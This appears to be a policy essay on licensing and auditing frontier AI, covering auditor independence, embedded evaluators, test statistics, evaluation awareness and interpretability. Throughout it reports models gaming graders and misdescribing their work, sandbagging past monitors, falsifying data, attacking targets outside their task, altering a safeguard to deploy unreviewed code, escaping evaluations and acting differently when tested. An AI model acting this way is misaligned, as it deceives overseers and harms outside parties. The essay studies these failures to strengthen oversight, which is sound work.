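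In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a missing report is illegal.

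Officials did not enforce the law well either. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. His staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Frontier developers would find it harder to escape notice in this way, because there are only a few of them and a threshold based on computation and revenue is harder to dispute than a test of how much a manager relies on software. But the city's experience is a serious warning for anyone who wants to license AI by use, because thousands of employers, banks and clinics would then have to decide whether the law applied to them. An authority could not notice a missing audit unless it knew which systems they use.

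### Who could do the Illinois audits

The Illinois law requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. But it doesn't create a licence, a register or a board that could discipline a bad auditor. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski say the law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. They run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company that could profit from such a profession.

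The Malackowskis think large accounting firms know how to check a company against its own rules but have not yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialised laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and don't normally certify compliance. The Malackowskis add that many of these laboratories have research relationships with the developers, and that the law forbids such relationships. This overstates the law, which by their own account bars a shared financial interest, because a laboratory can do research with a company without having one. The most practical solution may be for an accounting firm to lead the audit and a laboratory to do the technical work, a partnership that Brundage and colleagues also suggest.

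Normal rules on independence could make the shortage worse. In other fields, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same firm. It could take other work, but then it would have less time to specialise. Many of the best experts also own shares in the developers because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar these experts from leading an audit but let them help with it if they disclosed their shares.

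### Grading independence

Auditors increasingly use AI to do part of their work, which creates a conflict of a new kind. An audit firm might have no financial ties to a developer but rely on an AI system built on the developer's own model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions:

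- **Who controls the auditor?** A company that reviews itself gets 0, and an outside firm that it pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access.
- **Do the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit?** Tools from the same model family get a low grade. A human who repeats the check gets 3.
- **Could anyone have altered the evidence?** An AI agent's own account of its actions gets 0, and logs that the developer controls get 1. Higher grades require records that outsiders can check for tampering or invention.

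The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If an Illinois developer hired an outside firm, and human staff did the checking but relied on the developer's logs, the grades would be 2, 3 and 1, so the audit would get 1. Even full access to the weights and records wouldn't raise that grade if the developer could have changed them first. The rule is harsh, but it makes sense if the aim is to stop cheating, since a company that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest point.

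An audit is less trustworthy when the auditor's AI shares components with the developer's, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the developer's own checks miss 20% of faults and the auditor's AI also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12% do. If it is 1, both miss the same 20%, and the audit catches nothing the developer missed.

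Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. With n auditors and a correlation of r between their mistakes, the number of effectively independent opinions is:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much independent evidence as 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more at the same correlation never raises that figure above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a similar measurement, in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

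By one calculation, a conventional internal audit, in which a company's own team uses a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would find just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions chosen for the calculation, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's. It illustrates how badly such an audit could fail, but it doesn't measure how often real audits fail.

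Evidence can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 web addresses it was checking because it might have read only part of their contents. For 74 of the 82, it had stopped at exactly its own size limit. Its record of each page could have been authentic and still have left out the end. Ghanem and Al-Bander would therefore have auditors state what each record covers and what it omits.

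### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators had worked without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies they assessed.

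Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also admitted that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

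Anthropic has a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. The company can remove narrow kinds of information, but METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing what it covered.

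Evaluators at Anthropic still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR's access resembles the moderate assurance level but falls short of the high level, at which an auditor may examine anything. Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

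OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations' tasks and limits differ considerably, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
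| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI picks the staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
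| Goodfire | Analyse models during training and help to fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than auditing, because it will help improve the models it examines. Apollo's task is closer to an audit, but a company that picks the interviewees can leave out the employee who knows about a problem. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some praise for acting when the law didn't require it to, but that the terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also say the programme falls far short.

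Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and an assessor can't fix that by getting access to more files.

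Time is another limit on audits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had only six days on site to investigate. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

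Outsiders have found faults that AI companies missed. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research.

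Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and no law would stop either company from ending an arrangement after a report it disliked.

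## What can testing show about how a system will behave?

Even an evaluator working inside an AI company has to predict how a system will behave across millions of uses from a few hundred or a few thousand tests. Some tests measure capability, which is what a system can do under at least some conditions. Others measure tendency, which is how often it does something under particular conditions. A licensing body needs evidence about both, because a model may be able to write attack code but almost never do so unasked, while a weaker model may often lie about its work but be unable to do much damage.

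### What a system can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI left no deliberate way in and predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished.

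These results prove that both models can take over a network like this one without human guidance, but not that they could do the same to any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

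The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but this proves much less because it might have succeeded with better software around it, a bigger budget or a person steering it. AISI has found in other work that letting a model use more computation during a test changes the capability the test measures. It therefore describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities.

A developer that wants a licence because its model can't do something dangerous should have to show that capable people tried hard to make it succeed, with good tools, a generous budget and a version of the model without its safeguards. The finding should also expire, because someone may build better tools next year. Such findings are harder to trust if a model can fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed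 to detect this. OpenAI had instructed the model to underperform, so the result doesn't show that it tends to do so without instruction.

### What a system tends to do

How often a system behaves in a certain way depends on the situation, so no single rate describes it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates across 25 scenarios, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another set of tests in which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. Both figures could be correct, since the tests offered different opportunities to cheat.

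A system's behaviour also depends on its instructions. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces and measured how often they caused harm, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8% of cases, but in only 8.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-6 Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A licence that required the policy would therefore have made much more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol than to GPT-6 Astra.

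Developers often make such tests unusually difficult to find faults, so the failure rates can be much higher than in ordinary use. To get a more realistic figure, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and simulated how each model would have continued them. It found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one case, GPT-6 Astra changed a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. OpenAI warns that customers may use the model differently from its staff.

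### How much a clean record proves

An auditor may run a test many times and see no failures at all. Suppose a system fails with probability q in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

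| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the clean record alone can't establish this. When Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. An evaluator who had stopped after 1,000 runs would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials with prompts explaining the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no falsification. By the formula, the rate under those conditions could still be as high as 150 in a million.

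Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million trials without a failure. This may be practical for short questions, but not for long tasks. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 3 million such runs would cost about $500 million. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a licensing body will usually need some protection besides test results, such as limits on what the system can access.

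The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. Suppose an auditor runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%. Auditors should therefore report how many different scenarios they tested as well as the number of runs.

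A clean record also depends on noticing every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials doubles to 0.6%. When peralice tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, an automatic grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. These looked like grader mistakes at first because the model's explanations were so convincing, but a closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed what it did.

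The formula works for accidents but not for attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was a large improvement, but a licensing body that relied on the 99.79% figure would have greatly overestimated its safety against a persistent attacker.

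### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before allowing wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on connected systems were hard to reproduce in such a short review.

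Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse. This is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it may lead the model to behave differently. Developers and outside evaluators have found it in a large share of recent tests:

| Model | Who measured it | What they counted | Share of tests | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Written reasoning that showed awareness in simulated staff coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
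| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Written reasoning that showed awareness in tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal signs that awareness had shaped a choice | 43% | 35% for Mythos 5.1 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't show which company's model is more aware, but within each row the newer model has the higher rate. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given how much awareness the model showed and how little time there was. This weakens what anyone can infer from Apollo's 20,000 clean runs.

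A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticises the company for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested while giving little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. A licensing body would need that estimate to know whether a good test score overstated how well the model behaves outside tests.

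One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 7% of runs with the sentence and 34% without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the two rates were much closer, at 53% and 57%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single artificial task, so the roughly fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 should not be generalized to other tests.

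OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra is more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the simulated staff tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test. Awareness that appeared in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this method can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test and its reasoning didn't show it.

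Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November, the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In the second case, it may have taken the genuine warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

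Since the error can go in either direction, a regulator can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. It could require developers to run important tests both with and without signs that the model is being tested, and to report the difference. It would also need to renew the tests because, according to OpenAI, an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A finding that depended on a realistic test would then lapse once a new version of the model began to recognise the test.

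### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its task

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a task. AISI gave the model difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this behaviour.

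A licensing body could conclude that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its task in these simulations, and does so more often than the older models. The 29.2% attack rate can't be applied to real security tasks, because AISI chose conditions that made an attack more likely. The result is also better evidence of the model's tendency to attack than of its capability, since the simulated developers may have been easier to deceive than real ones.

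OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, reports a different figure for a test of the same kind, in which the model showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The two figures may count different actions or come from different sets of runs, and an auditor should find out which before relying on either. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the card's figure fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. Clearer instructions helped greatly but would be a poor safeguard on their own. At a rate of 0.4%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 40 attacks, and 2 failures in 500 are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%.

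AISI says the main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. The result would be much less alarming if the model attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake. But in some earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task, and a model that made the same mistake could attack a real target.

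OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. The company gave them extremely hard security problems and left a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit in real use. If developers could choose which results to submit, OpenAI could have submitted only this test. A licensing body should therefore choose the essential tests itself and require developers to disclose the others. It might then license GPT-6 Astra for ordinary office work but not for unsupervised security tests on a live network.

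### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the time horizon it calculated depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

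| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit on the first count and above it on the other two, and even the interval for the first extends past 24 hours. Whoever had the burden of proof would fail on this evidence, whether the developer had to prove that the model was below the limit or the government had to prove that it was above.

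A regulator could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how to treat cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense in a test of whether a model can do honest work, but less sense in a test of whether the model is dangerous, since finding a forbidden shortcut can itself be a dangerous skill. The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

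METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment is reasonable, but a licensing body would want someone independent to check those scores. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

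METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch such open misbehaviour, it would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that the model is better behaved or that its faults are harder to find. METR thinks testing before release can't settle such a question without deep access to the company's internal systems.

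### When testing does the harm

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations. According to OpenAI, extremely hard hacking problems were central to the incident, and the company later built its test with the forbidden target around similar problems. In 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on that test, the model's reasoning included speculation about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. Test sites may therefore need to isolate agents from one another as well as from the internet. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all tool use by its Astra models with a system that can alert staff to stop the work. It also requires a model to pass a new alignment test before wider internal use.

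Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. It has since described four such incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Independent evaluators can evidently make dangerous mistakes too. In these tests, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left Claude connected to the real internet.

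AISI had an incident of its own on 28 July. It asked agents to break into a simulated network, and gave them real internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions that AISI identified, and that another company's models took the rest. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised by the outcome, because AISI had turned off the safeguards while leaving the agents with internet access.

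All these tests took place before or outside any decision to release a model, so a licence that begins at release would have prevented none of them. A regulator could instead require permission to run the most dangerous tests, as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and allow the tests only at secure sites. This would make it harder for small auditors to enter a field that already has too few, unless several could share a site. Government evaluators should have to meet the same standard.

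The internet should be off by default at such a site, and the isolation should hold even if the model tries to get out. SecurityBrief UK reports that after its July incident, AISI restricted internet access in its cyber tests, added live monitoring and began to review whether its containment depended on a model's restraint. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The setup error there again gave models more access than intended, but only to other parts of the simulation.

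Isolating a system makes a test safer but less like real use, and may make the test easier for a model to recognise. A licensing body could therefore begin with isolated tests, then allow a small, closely monitored release, and use the results to decide whether to allow wider use. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends a similar shift towards staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Monitored use would provide the realistic evidence that isolated tests can't, but it would expose some people to the system while its safety was still uncertain. A staged release is therefore a poor way to test for a catastrophe that a single failure could cause.

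## Can an audit find out a system's reasons?

Two systems can pass the same tests for different reasons. Suppose an auditor gives two AI agents 1,000 chances to make an unauthorised payment, and neither makes one. One declines because the payment breaks a rule, and the other because it has detected monitoring. Their test results are identical, but only the first is safe to leave unsupervised.

### Four kinds of reason

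"Reason" can mean several things when applied to a machine. Suppose a bank's AI agent refuses Maria a loan.

| Kind of reason | In Maria's case | How an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: what produced the decision | Her postcode pushed her score below the cut-off | Change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes |
| Goal: an outcome that the system represents internally and steers towards | Fewer unpaid loans | Look for the same aim behind many decisions, or for traces of it inside the model |
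| Stated explanation: what the system gives as its reason | The letter to Maria blames her low income | Compare the letter with the cause |
| Justification: grounds that other people could accept | Her income is too low to repay the loan under a lawful rule that covers everyone | Check her finances and the law |

An audit can establish any one of these without the others. The auditor might prove that the postcode caused the refusal without knowing whether the agent has a goal. The letter misstates the cause, but the refusal could still be justified if Maria can't afford the loan.

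Some audits can work without finding out a system's reasons. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability. They define a system as auditable if outsiders can check it systematically against a standard, even when nobody can explain how it works. For example, a bank's lending could fail a discrimination audit on its results alone. Verma and colleagues add that explanations still make an audit more effective.

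### The pneumonia model

A licence covers future uses, and an auditor can test only a few of them in advance. Knowing a system's reasons helps the auditor predict how it will behave in the rest. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a now-standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that having asthma lowered a patient's risk.

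Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew they were in especially great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The records therefore showed their risk with intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of asthma patients would die if treated at home, 5% die after intensive care, and 10% of other patients die. A model that fits the records will give asthma patients a risk of 5%, half that of everyone else. If hospitals then send 1,000 of them home, 150 will die instead of 50. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the asthma patients in those records also had intensive care.

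The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule. Nobody could read their most accurate model, a neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but decided not to use it on patients because it might have contained similar mistakes they didn't know about.

The rule showed only a cause, which was that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Someone also had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see why this was a terrible basis for sending people home. An auditor with full access to the model but no doctor on the team could easily have missed the problem.

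### What models write about their reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Auditors can read it with little effort and no special tools. It is good evidence of what caused the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they often test faithfulness by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had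 used one, so an auditor who relied on its written reasoning would have missed the hint in the other 75%. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases.

*Lie to Me* (2026), which surveys this research, describes a more encouraging test in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But the test used only hints that pushed the model to agree with the user, and a more faithful model can still leave out a great deal.

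Planted hints are artificial, so a model might explain itself better in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is giving the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. A tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than the arguments do. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

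Other researchers change the reasoning itself, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps probably had little effect on the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. An auditor therefore can't measure a model's faithfulness on mathematics problems and assume the same figure for medical advice.

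The survey also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what matters. A model might write only steps it really used but leave out the most important one. Monitorability is more useful to a licensing authority, which wants to know whether a monitor would notice a dangerous plan. Even incomplete reasoning can help, for example if a model writes that it will falsify a result, but an auditor learns much less when no such statement appears.

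In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. This weakens OpenAI's earlier evidence that the model's good results weren't due to awareness of being tested, because that evidence relied on its written reasoning. A licensing authority should therefore want monitorability measured again for each new model, since a monitor that worked well on one model may miss more on the next.

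### Looking inside the model

Auditors can also examine the computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the one, as children learn to do at school. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. This doesn't show that the model was lying, because it had probably learned to explain addition from human writing and to do addition in some other way.

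Tracing a computation in this detail takes a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in many layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, its internal state. The lens estimates which words a given state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in the state at one layer, h, changes the final state, and averaged the result over positions in 1,000 prompts:

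J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

They then multiplied a state by J and converted the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words give a rough idea of what the model is processing, even if it never writes them.

These words sometimes showed what the model left hidden in its output. In one test, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. In its reply, the model ignored the results and described research progress it had invented. An auditor who saw only the reply might have thought the model had overlooked the results, but while it was reading them, the top words in the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model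 switched to this plan, before it had written any word about deception.

A word's appearance in the lens doesn't prove that the concept influenced the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested for that influence in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%.

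Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused to blackmail in most of the altered runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong. A clean record can therefore mislead. If the runs were independent, 180 runs without a failure would put the upper bound on the blackmail rate at about 1.7%, but that bound would apply only where the model could recognise a test. The 7% figure doesn't estimate the rate in real use either, because suppressing so many signals may have disturbed the model in other ways.

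The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single word or word fragment, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Automatic computations can bypass the part of the model that it reads, and a harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient. An auditor should take an alarming result seriously but shouldn't treat an unremarkable one as proof of safety. An outside auditor would also need the model's weights, or would have to trust the developer to run the analysis.

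### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden goals by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the language model to satisfy those biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

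Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but a comparison with one unsuccessful team can't show how much the access helped.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to a model with the same planted objective. "Reward" and "bias" were among the model's top 25 words even on unrelated questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers already knew the objective and looked for those two words. Someone who didn't know it would have seen them in a list with "assistant" and "chat" and had to guess that they mattered.

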